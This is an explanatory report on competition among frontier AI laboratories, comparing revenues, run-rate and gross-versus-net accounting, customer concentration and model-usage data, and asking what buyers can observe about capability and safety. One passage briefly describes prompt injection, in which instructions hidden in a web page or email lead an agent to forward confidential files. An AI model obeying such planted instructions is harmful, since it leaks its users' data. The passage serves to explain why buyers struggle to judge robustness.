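# Competition among frontier AI laboratories, and what the market reveals about how capable and how safe their products are

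## Who competes at the frontier, and what would it mean for the market to sort their products?

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. As of December 2026 only a handful of companies do this, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. SpaceXAI and Meta follow at some distance, and several Chinese developers, chiefly Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, compete largely on price and on the openness of their models. All of these companies make large language models, which are programs that read text, code or images, write text or code in reply, and can increasingly operate other software. Training and running the models takes enormous amounts of compute (chips, data centers and the power they draw), which the companies pay for out of sales, investors' money or the profits of older businesses.

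Outsiders see little of what happens inside these companies, but they can see what customers buy, how models score on tests, who rents computing capacity to whom and what investors pay for shares. It is hard to tell how much this reveals about which developer has the more capable product, and probably harder to tell whether it reveals anything about which is safer.

### The competitors

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and earns about half its revenue from consumers and half from businesses. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying users, according to company statements and reporting by The Information relayed in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026). ChatGPT also carries advertising. Businesses buy Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and pay by use to build the GPT models into their own software.

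Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It makes the Claude models and sells mostly to businesses. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports from the company's share-offering documents that about 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000, while users of the business version who do not write code bring in less than $75 a month each on average.

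Google sells its Gemini models to consumers, developers and companies, and can put them in its existing search engine, phone operating system and office suite. It also designs its own AI chips. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) points out that much of what businesses pay Google for AI is included in their bills for Google Workspace and Google Cloud, so counts of spending on models don't include it.

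SpaceXAI, formerly the separate company xAI, is the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. It sells its Grok models to consumers and developers and rents out computing capacity. Meta offers an AI assistant to users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and developers know it best for Llama, a family of downloadable models. Pejic dismisses both Llama and Grok as lacking clout in the market.

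The Chinese competitors include Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, offers the Kimi chat service and sells developers access to the models behind it. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, runs a free chat service and sells access to its models at very low prices. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, sells its Qwen models mainly to its cloud customers. All three have published models for anyone to download, though Alibaba does not publish some of its strongest.

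### What they sell

The product most people know is the chat subscription, which charges a flat monthly fee for more use than the free version allows. *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile of Anthropic by the investment firm InterCapital, lists Claude Pro at $20 a month and Claude Max at $100 to $200.

Companies that want a model inside their own software use an API, the interface through which their programs send requests to the model. The model's developer charges them per token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of a longer one. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million tokens written (invented but realistic prices). A request in which the model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000 then costs 10 cents plus 5 cents, and a million such requests a day cost $150,000. InterCapital describes the API as Anthropic's largest source of revenue, with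 no minimum commitment; large customers can also reserve capacity at a fixed rate.

Coding agents use tokens much faster. An agent such as Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code reads a project's files, plans a change, writes it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times for one task. At the prices above, 200 rounds cost $30. Anthropic sells a similar agent for office work, Claude Cowork, which opens files and operates applications for the user.

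Many businesses use a model without dealing with its developer. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, notes that customers can reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, where cloud companies resell models alongside storage and servers. A bank with an Amazon contract can add Claude without approving a new supplier. Google thus earns money from a direct rival's product. Resale also makes Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues harder to compare. Dina (2026) explains in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the two companies count partner sales differently.

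The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, and any company with suitable chips can then run the model and sell access to it. These hosts compete and have no training costs to recover, which pushes prices down. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied usage records from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. They found open models 90 percent cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. The developer may also earn nothing when others run its model, so a popular open model can add almost nothing to its developer's revenue.

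### What sorting means

A market sorts products when customers, money and compute flow to the better ones. In the simplest version, a buyer tries two models and moves its spending to the one it prefers. The favored developer earns more and can raise capital more easily. It uses the money to buy more compute and train a stronger model, which attracts more buyers. Pejic even writes that in frontier AI cash "often translates linearly to model quality". That looks too strong, since Pejic's own list of companies without clout includes Meta, which has never been short of cash.

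Sorting requires that buyers can observe quality, that they care about it and that they can switch.

Capability is the easiest quality to observe, and even rivals sometimes agree on who is ahead. In July 2026, Elon Musk said that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). But buyers can observe only what a laboratory has released. A developer may have a much stronger or much more dangerous model that no customer has used.

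Buyers care about a difference in quality when it matters enough to affect what they buy. A law firm that loses a client over an invented citation has good reason to pay for accuracy. A shop that uses a model to sort incoming email may be content with a cheap one, and the market hasn't failed if that shop buys the weaker model.

Switching models can be difficult even when moving from one API to another takes only a few lines of code. A company may have tuned its instructions to one model's habits, trained its staff on one coding agent and put one supplier through a security review. Some companies keep their options open by using models from several developers at once, which economists call multihoming. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model had grown, but that most firms still concentrated their use on one. They interpreted this as experimentation rather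 than lasting reliance on several suppliers. They also found frequent turnover among the leading models in the same records, so dependence on one model at a time evidently did not stop the ranking from changing.

They also found that no single model dominated across all uses. One model may be best for programming and another for translation. If programmers choose the first and translators choose the second, the market is sorting well, even with no overall winner. So it makes more sense to ask whether buyers sort products by a particular attribute than whether they sort them at all.

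It is harder to infer quality from sales than sales from quality, because customers also switch products for other reasons. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, from June 2026, put Anthropic ahead in the AI race "thanks largely to its early focus on enterprise customers", which is as much about strategy as about models. When OpenAI recovered in the autumn, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credited competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents, but the revenue total doesn't show how much each contributed. Google can also gain users by adding Gemini to programs people already use.

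### What buyers can see, and when

Economists have a standard way of describing how much a buyer knows. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated the qualities a buyer can judge by inspection before paying, which he called search qualities, from experience qualities, which come to light only with use. His examples, repeated four years later by Nelson, in *Advertising as Information*, are the style of a dress and the taste of canned tuna. The buyer's main power over an experience quality is to buy again or not. Nelson wrote the seller's profit in a form that comes to

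profit = mI + mIr − A

where m is the margin on each sale, I the number of first-time sales, r the probability that a first-time buyer comes back and A the cost of advertising. He used it to work out when honest advertising pays. If a false claim would not raise the profit on first-time sales, the seller's interest lies in raising r, and r is higher when the product matches its description. The same reasoning applies to quality itself: bad tuna lowers r.

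Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which remain expensive to judge even after purchase. In the usual example, a repaired car runs again, but its owner cannot tell whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of doctors and their families. The obvious explanation is that doctors know when an operation is unnecessary, though they may also differ from other patients in other ways. In Nelson's formula, r does not respond to a credence quality, so a seller who provides more of it gains no repeat customers and, if it costs anything to provide, loses margin.

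AI products have attributes of all these kinds, and some, such as price, are harder to classify than they look. The price per token is a search attribute because developers publish it. But buyers want finished tasks, and the number of tokens a task takes varies from model to model, which makes the cost per task an experience attribute. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Claude Opus 5, but a customer can confirm that saving only by running both models on its own work.

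Buyers judge coding skill by experience. Published test scores give some indication of it, but programmers find out within days whether an agent's changes work, and they tell each other. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that people disliked several successive versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and considers this part of the reason Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter.

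Factual reliability falls between an experience quality and a credence quality. Buyers will catch errors on subjects they know, but those who most need accuracy are often the least able to check it. They ask because they don't know the answer, and they may never find out that the one they got was wrong, since a model can state a false answer as fluently as a true one.

Buyers mostly have to take a product's resistance to attack on trust. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email, hoping that an agent will read and obey them, for example by forwarding confidential files. A company whose agent has run for six months without incident does not know whether the agent is robust or nobody has attacked it. A large bank can hire specialists to test this by attacking its systems, but a dentist's office cannot.

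The risk of catastrophic misuse, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, is close to a pure credence attribute, a quality that buyers cannot judge even after using the product. Suppose one model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of contributing to a disaster and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance. A year without a disaster is 99 percent likely with the first model and 99.9 percent likely with the second, so observing one shifts the odds that a given model is the safer of the two by less than 1 percent. Ten such years shift them by less than 10 percent. Customers would get strong evidence of the difference only after a disaster.

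According to Rijo, Anthropic tells investors that Claude follows written rules about safety and honesty, and that this is one reason businesses choose it. Nelson used Pepto-Bismol to explain which advertising claims buyers can believe. They can believe that it is a stomach remedy, because a maker that lied about its purpose would gain little. But they learn nothing from the claim that it is the most soothing remedy, because its makers would have an incentive to say so even if it were the least soothing. Buyers likewise learn nothing from a developer's claim that its model is the safest unless someone outside the company can test it.

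### Capability and the several kinds of safety

Capability is what a model can do when asked, while safety concerns the harm that follows from building, selling and using it. A more capable model can be less safe. For example, a model that is better at finding flaws in software is worth more both to a company repairing its own code and to a thief trying to break in.

"Safety" covers at least three things that matter to different people. One is reliability for the buyer, meaning that the product does the job without inventing facts, deleting files or leaking the buyer's data. Reliability overlaps with capability, and buyers care about it and can partly observe it, so ordinary competition should improve it somewhat.

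Another is the protection of users, who often don't choose the product or pay for it. For example, a hospital may buy a chatbot for its patients to talk to. Many ChatGPT users pay nothing, and some are teenagers or in distress. If a product harms users, the buyer may find out late, or only through a lawsuit.

The last is the protection of everyone else, such as a company that a criminal breaks into with a model's help, or the public if a developer loses control of a powerful system. Economists call harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller an externality. Unlike the credence problem, it would not be removed by better information alone. A firm might have to choose between two equally good coding agents, one of them 10 percent cheaper and the other half as likely to help an attacker against a third party. Even if the firm knew both numbers exactly, the cheaper agent would save it money,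 while the safer one would mostly benefit strangers. Conscience, liability or regulation could change the firm's choice. A seller's own commitments could also change it by limiting what is on offer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. That duty binds Anthropic's directors, but it gives customers no reason of their own to pay more.

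## What do the laboratories' revenues show, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's was about $10 billion. The other frontier laboratories don't provide comparable figures. Google bills for much of its AI as part of other services, and SpaceX's AI revenue includes both sales of Grok and rent for computing capacity. Even the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's annualized revenue can be $31 billion or $1 billion, depending on the month and the accounting method.

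### The record up to the third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's growth began from a small base. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, relays a Reuters report that revenue rose twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, which implies about $380 million in 2024. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic's revenue first passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026.

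Anthropic's recent quarterly figures in the table below come from its amended filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as summarized by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's figures come from Dina, who drew on press reports of what the company told its investors. The first-quarter figures and OpenAI's figure for 2025 are estimates calculated from the reported totals and growth rates. The adjusted operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue, excluding stock-based pay and, for Anthropic, some charitable charges.

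| Quarter | Anthropic revenue | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic adjusted margin | OpenAI adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.4bn | about $3.4bn | | |
| Q1 2026 | about $4.7bn | about $5.7bn | | |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6bn | $6.7bn | 19% | −150% |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0bn | $10.0bn | 15% | −109% |

The two companies grew at almost the same rate in the third quarter, Anthropic by 47 percent and OpenAI by nearly 50. In the second quarter, Anthropic had grown by 144 percent and OpenAI by 18. Growth rates naturally fall as a company gets bigger, but Anthropic also slowed in dollars, adding about $6.9 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. OpenAI added $1 billion and then $3.3 billion.

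Price cuts explain little of Anthropic's slowdown. The company told investors that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its third-quarter revenue. Adding that back raises its growth only from 47 to about 52 percent. Mowshowitz partly blames unpopular versions of Claude Opus. He also mentions data retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model and the claim that customers use less AI in the summer. The seasonal explanation looks weak, since OpenAI's growth sped up over the same months.

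Both companies lost money on operations. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to computing capacity that the company bought at short notice and high prices. A further $2 billion went to non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, a figure that excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Pejic writes that OpenAI's operating losses were 24 times Anthropic's. That ratio appears to come from adding the stock pay back to OpenAI's loss, and it seems more precise than it is because Anthropic's loss was close to zero. The difference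 in dollars is more stable, at about $13 billion for the quarter whether one counts stock pay for both companies or for neither.

Operating losses are a poor measure of product quality. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for developing future models. A laboratory can therefore swing from profit to loss by deciding to train a bigger model, without its customers noticing any difference. OpenAI also pays to serve more than a billion people who use ChatGPT without a subscription.

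Anthropic's net losses are even less informative, because most of them came from a rise in the value of its own shares. The company had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and the company has to record the increase as a loss. This accounting adjustment made up $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026. The same kind of charge made up $34 billion of the $42 billion net loss in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the loss on operations that year was a little over $8 billion.

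Anthropic's figures come from a filing for which the company is legally liable to buyers of its shares. OpenAI's come from journalists who saw investor documents or spoke to people familiar with them, and the company declined to comment. Anthropic's filing allows a rough test of such press reports. Before the amended version appeared, Mowshowitz cited Bloomberg's figures for Anthropic's third quarter, which were $16.8 billion of revenue and an adjusted margin of 11 percent. The filing gave $16.96 billion and 15 percent, so the reported revenue was right to within 1 percent and the reported margin was about a quarter too low. This is only one case, but it suggests that OpenAI's reported revenue of $10 billion is roughly right and that its reported margin is less reliable.

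### Why run rates disagree

Investors follow annualized revenue as the clearest signal of demand at both companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Also called the run rate, it is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The simplest version multiplies the last quarter by four:

Anthropic: 4 × $16.96 billion ≈ $68 billion

OpenAI: 4 × $10 billion = $40 billion

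Anthropic told the SEC that its revenue run rate was about $81 billion as of October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Other reports put OpenAI's at $50 billion or $70 billion.

Anthropic's figures differ because they cover different periods. A quarter's revenue reflects a company's average size around the middle of the quarter, in this case mid-August. Twelve times September's revenue reflects its size a month later, and twelve times October's reflects its size a month after that. The October figure was $10 billion higher than the one for September 30, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), so the September figure must have been about $71 billion. Growth within the quarter therefore accounts for $3 billion of the $13 billion gap between the quarterly figure of $68 billion and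 the October figure of $81 billion, and growth in October accounts for the other $10 billion.

The quarterly totals hide changes in Anthropic's monthly growth. Multiplying its second-quarter revenue by four gives an annual rate of $46 billion for mid-May, the middle of the quarter. Revenue then grew by about 14 percent a month to mid-August, about 5 percent up to September, and 14 percent again in October. The faster growth in October fits Mowshowitz's guess that growth would pick up in the fourth quarter.

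There are two reasons to be careful with the October jump. First, October has one more day than September, so a run rate based on calendar months would rise by 3 percent even if daily spending stayed the same. Second, the jump hardly appears in data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bill payments and tracks what its customers spend on AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian 2026) reports that these customers' spending on Anthropic's tokens rose by only 0.5 percent in October and their spending on OpenAI's by 2.1 percent. Both findings could be true. About half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud companies, and Ramp's records probably show those purchases as payments to Amazon or Google. Ramp may also have few very large corporations among its customers. Still, Ramp's data alone would suggest that Anthropic had stalled in a month when Anthropic's own figures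 show very fast growth.

OpenAI's $50 billion run rate is harder to reconcile with its quarterly revenue. Dina reports that the company gave investors this figure for the end of September. If it is twelve times September's revenue, OpenAI earned about $4.2 billion that month and $5.8 billion in July and August combined, which puts September more than 40 percent above the average of the previous two months. Demand for new models could explain the increase. But a run rate can also be based on less than a month of revenue. If a company multiplies revenue from its best recent week by 52, it treats a burst of interest after a product launch as if it would last all year.

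Read as a forecast, a run rate is usually too low for a company growing this fast. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists Anthropic's run rate as $14 billion in February 2026, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April. The company then earned more than twice the February figure in the first nine months of the year. The run rate would be too high if customers left, and Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's contracts let them cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, which is less than it earned in the second quarter. That makes its revenue risky for investors, but it also means that revenue should quickly reflect a change of mind among buyers.

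### Gross and net revenue

The difference between $50 billion and $70 billion for OpenAI comes from how it counts sales through partners. Suppose a company pays $100 to use a model through a cloud provider, and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic uses gross reporting, so it records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. Under net reporting, a developer records only the remaining $80 as revenue. If the developer then spends $50 running the model, its profit is $30 under both methods, but its margin is 30 percent under gross reporting and 37.5 percent under net.

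OpenAI uses net reporting for some of its partner sales, including some through Microsoft. Both gross and net reporting can comply with US accounting rules. The choice depends on whether the developer is an agent in the sale or the principal, which controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal. The accounting professor Francine McKenna, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about which role they play.

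In September 2026 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion, but in October the Financial Times put it at close to $50 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) describes the lower figure as $20 billion short of what the company had told investors a month earlier. The gap does not reflect lost revenue, because the higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the two companies (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

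The adjustment matters much more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower its revenue by about 6 to 10 percent. Gross reporting raises OpenAI's by 40 percent. Applying each method to both companies at the end of September gives:

| Run rate, end of September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own method | $71bn | $50bn | $21bn |
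| Both net | $64–67bn | $50bn | $14–17bn |
| Both gross | $71bn | $70bn | $1bn |

The asymmetry probably arises because OpenAI's partners keep a much larger share of what customers pay. About 48 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2026 have gone through cloud partners, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). If net reporting would remove 6 to 10 percent of Anthropic's total revenue, those partners would be keeping roughly 13 to 21 percent of the sales they handle. OpenAI's partners would have to keep $20 billion a year. Customers would then be spending $40 billion a year on OpenAI's models through partners if the partners kept half of each sale, or $25 billion if they kept four fifths.

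Net revenue is closer to what a developer has left to spend on compute and staff, but gross revenue is the better measure of which models customers prefer, because it counts what customers pay, whoever ends up with the money. By that measure, Anthropic's lead among paying customers was probably much smaller than the headline comparison suggests. If the September adjustment applied to the whole third quarter, Anthropic's $17 billion would compare with about $14 billion for OpenAI, rather than $10 billion. The $70 billion figure is the weak point, because OpenAI calculated it for investors while raising money and outsiders can't check the partner sales behind it. It would be rash to conclude that the two companies are level or to treat the $7 billion gap in quarterly revenue as a measure of demand.

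### A few similar buyers

Most of this money comes from very few customers. Kharazian finds that 1 percent of businesses on Ramp supply 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. The median firm in that top 1 percent spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, more than 600 times the $16.32 that the median firm overall spends. Anthropic's filing also shows concentrated revenue, although it covers a different group of customers. Two unnamed buyers each supplied 12 percent of the company's revenue in 2025. In 2026 no single customer has exceeded 10 percent, but the five largest together have supplied about a quarter, McEachran reports. First-half revenue was $16.28 billion, so a quarter would be about $4 billion.

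Revenue weights customers by how much they spend, so a few large customers can shift it more than many small ones. In a market of 1,000 firms, ten might account for 80 percent of the spending in equal parts. If three of those ten switched from one developer to another, 24 percent of the revenue would move, compared with 20 percent if all 990 of the other firms switched.

The large buyers also resemble each other. Most of Ramp's top 1 percent are companies backed by venture capital, in technology, finance and technical services, and Kharazian describes the group as highly correlated. They probably hire similar programmers, who read the same reviews and try the same tools in the same week. This reduces how much their agreement proves. If n buyers each form an opinion of a model, and any two opinions have correlation ρ, their average is only as informative as the average of

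n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. With 100 buyers and a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), that comes to about two. So when a hundred start-ups move to the same coding agent within a month, an outsider should be somewhat impressed, but nowhere near as impressed as by a hundred separate discoveries.

Customers are mostly judging the models' code. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service teams came next with 13.3 percent, up from 0.8 percent in June. A developer whose model was excellent at legal research or at teaching children could win every customer in that field and barely increase its revenue. Revenue may carry some information about how reliable coding agents are, because engineering teams will notice an agent that deletes files or breaks a build, but those teams have no particular reason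 to find out how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager.

Still, a firm that spends $10,200 per employee per month has good reason to compare models carefully, and its programmers can tell whether the code works. The median firm spends $16.32 per employee, too little to make the same comparison worthwhile. Ramp's customers also put 69.5 percent of their spending into the most advanced models, although cheaper ones exist, so capability evidently matters to the people who spend most. Revenue is therefore probably a good guide to which models well-informed programmers find most useful, and a poor guide to anything else.

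Some large customers may also represent many smaller ones. 程 reports a guess among investors that Anthropic's two biggest buyers in 2025 were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that let programmers choose among models from several developers. Neither company has confirmed this. If the guess is right, their payments reflected the choices of many individual programmers, and Anthropic's revenue was less concentrated than it looks, although the tools' default settings would still have influenced those choices.

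### Users and revenue

Pejic describes ChatGPT as still dominant among consumers, though its lead is shrinking. Anthropic has the higher revenue because a heavy business user is worth thousands of times more than a typical consumer. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company's enterprise business had doubled in the third quarter and now supplied more than half of total revenue.

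These statements allow a rough estimate of OpenAI's revenue from consumers. If businesses supplied half of its $10 billion, consumers supplied about $5 billion, or roughly $4 for the quarter from each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Advertising adds little so far, with an annual run rate that OpenAI put at $1 billion in August, according to Landymore. At the median firm in Ramp's top 1 percent, AI costs about $30,600 per employee per quarter, as much as OpenAI earns from more than 7,000 ChatGPT users. The estimate also provides a check on OpenAI's figures. Subtracting advertising from the $5 billion and dividing the rest among nearly 100 million subscribers gives about $16 a month each, which is believable for a service with plans at several prices.

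If OpenAI's business revenue doubled to about $5 billion, it rose by about $2.5 billion, roughly three quarters of the company's total increase. OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic in Anthropic's main market, sales to businesses, and the size of ChatGPT's audience contributed little to that gain.

User numbers and revenue also measure different kinds of preference. A person who uses ChatGPT for free may have chosen it because it is familiar, without learning of a rival's somewhat better model. Revenue at least shows that buyers were willing to pay, but it depends on prices as well as use, and prices have been falling quickly. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 21 percent in October, while their total AI spending rose by 1.65 percent. If all of that spending had gone on tokens, they would have used about 29 percent more of them. Part of the price drop may reflect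 customers choosing cheaper models rather than developers cutting prices.

OpenAI cut its prices sharply in the autumn, and its quarterly revenue still rose by nearly half. Where it cut prices, use must have grown faster than revenue, so the revenue figures understate how much work customers moved to its models.

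## Do customers move to the models that score best?

Customers adopt new models within weeks, but they often pass over the one with the highest score. Many move to the next model from a developer they already use, and others pick one that is cheaper or built into a tool they like. The evidence comes from records of which models people run and whom businesses pay.

### Which models people run

Demirer and colleagues give the fullest account of what buyers do when they can choose among nearly all models. They collected the price, speed and daily use of several hundred models from OpenRouter's website, partly through archived copies. OpenRouter handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025. They matched the models to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines eight benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to score models) in mathematics, science, coding and similar fields.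 The matched models handled 87 percent of the tokens. To study individual firms, they used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud for July 2023 to June 2025. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and a third has a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps. Programming accounts for nearly half of recent use and role-play for about 15 percent, so an AI lab's share on OpenRouter is not a reliable measure of its share of the whole market.

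The leading models changed quickly. The ten most used in December 2025 handled about 60 percent of all tokens. In September the same ten had handled about 30 percent, and in February none of them existed. The ranking of developers also changed. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 percent early in the year, Google's passed 40 percent by midyear, and the share of xAI (now SpaceXAI) rose sharply after it released Grok Code Fast 1 in late August.

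Such turnover may reflect speed, price and distribution more than quality. xAI sold Grok Code Fast 1 as a fast, cheap coding model. It spread through subsidized prices and partnerships with coding apps, and users of one popular app, Roo Code, got it free.

Usage shifted toward higher-scoring models over the year. The median token came from a model scoring 0.30 on the index in January and 0.44 at the end of the year, when the best models scored above 0.7. But about 90 percent of tokens still came from models scoring 0.6 or less. The models used for programming averaged 0.51, while those used for translation averaged 0.32. Customers paid an average of $0.16 per million tokens read for legal work, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimization. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people pay more for accuracy when mistakes are expensive, although many of the legal customers were probably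 building apps rather than advising clients.

Scores also explain little about prices. The index alone accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in price between models, and adding whether a model is open-weight, along with a couple of technical features, raises that to 42 percent. When the authors compared models with the same score, allowing for age and developer, they got a coefficient of −2.00 for open weights on the logarithm of price. That corresponds to a discount of

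1 − e^(−2.00) ≈ 0.86

or close to 90 percent. Their introduction puts the open-weight share of tokens consistently below 30 percent. Their own weekly series doesn't quite bear this out, since it climbs from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August before returning to 25 percent in December. So the discount did attract customers for a while, and many of them then left for cheap closed models such as Grok Code Fast 1.

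The paper compares the use of leading models in the 20 days before and after a release to see where a new model's users come from. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much use as the new model gained, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Claude 4 Sonnet later took users from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same way. These customers were moving to a better model from the same developer.

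Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 gained users without visible losses for other models, which the paper interprets as market growth. This may overstate the growth, because a programmer who stopped buying Claude directly from Anthropic and began using free Grok through OpenRouter would look the same in these records as someone new to the market.

### How buyers respond to price

Good models tend to be both expensive and popular, so comparing prices with sales across models would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues needed prices that differed while quality stayed the same. They found them among open-weight models, which several companies host at different prices. Their preferred estimate is

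log(tokens) = −1.11 × log(price) + other terms

where the other terms cover speed, delay, the length of text the host accepts, lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in demand for each model. The −1.11 is the price elasticity. A host that cuts its price by 10 percent gains about 12 percent more use and about 1 percent more revenue. With the usual margin of error, the elasticity could be anywhere from about −0.7 to −1.5, so the host might also lose revenue.

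This response to price is surprisingly weak. Hosts of the same model sell nearly the same thing, so one would expect buyers to move to the cheapest. Some of the response doesn't come from buyers, because OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many requests, partly by price.

We can't infer from the estimate how many customers would leave Anthropic if OpenAI cut its prices, because developers of closed models almost never changed their prices during the study. Weighted by use, the chance of a price change in any week was 0.9 percent for closed models, compared with 10.5 percent for open-weight models.

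The paper argues that demand for all models together must respond less to price than demand for a single host, since a customer can leave one host without using fewer tokens overall. Falling prices should then reduce total spending in the short run. Ramp's figures for October 2026 show roughly 29 percent more tokens at prices 21 percent lower, a ratio of about 1.1 when both changes are measured in logs, but they don't test the argument because use was growing anyway.

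### One model or several

In the Azure records, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to nearly 50 percent in mid-2025. Even so, most firms that used several models did over 90 percent of their usage on one of them.

But Azure is a poor place to observe competition between developers, because during those years it sold mainly OpenAI's models, along with some from xAI and open-weight developers. A firm that used two sizes of GPT counts as using several models, while a firm that used GPT on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud counts as using one. The version that Demirer and colleagues later published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, without Peng, uses only the OpenRouter data. Its abstract lists neither the price elasticity nor the concentration on one model, which are probably the two least reliable findings.

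The study also can't show why a customer preferred one model to another with the same score. Fradkin (2025) had found the same problem in *Demand for LLMs*, using OpenRouter data from January to April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens read and scored 60.4 percent on the Aider polyglot coding benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent, yet customers used Claude far more. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark didn't measure, benefited from its brand, or worked better with particular coding tools.

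The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the benchmark. Claude's score came from a run without extended reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was a reasoning model. Gemini had also been out for less than three weeks when Fradkin's data ended, and its first version on OpenRouter was free but had tight usage limits. Google's share of OpenRouter passed 40 percent a few months later, so many customers did eventually move. But scores don't easily explain why programmers mostly stayed with Claude until Grok Code Fast 1 arrived.

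### Whom businesses pay

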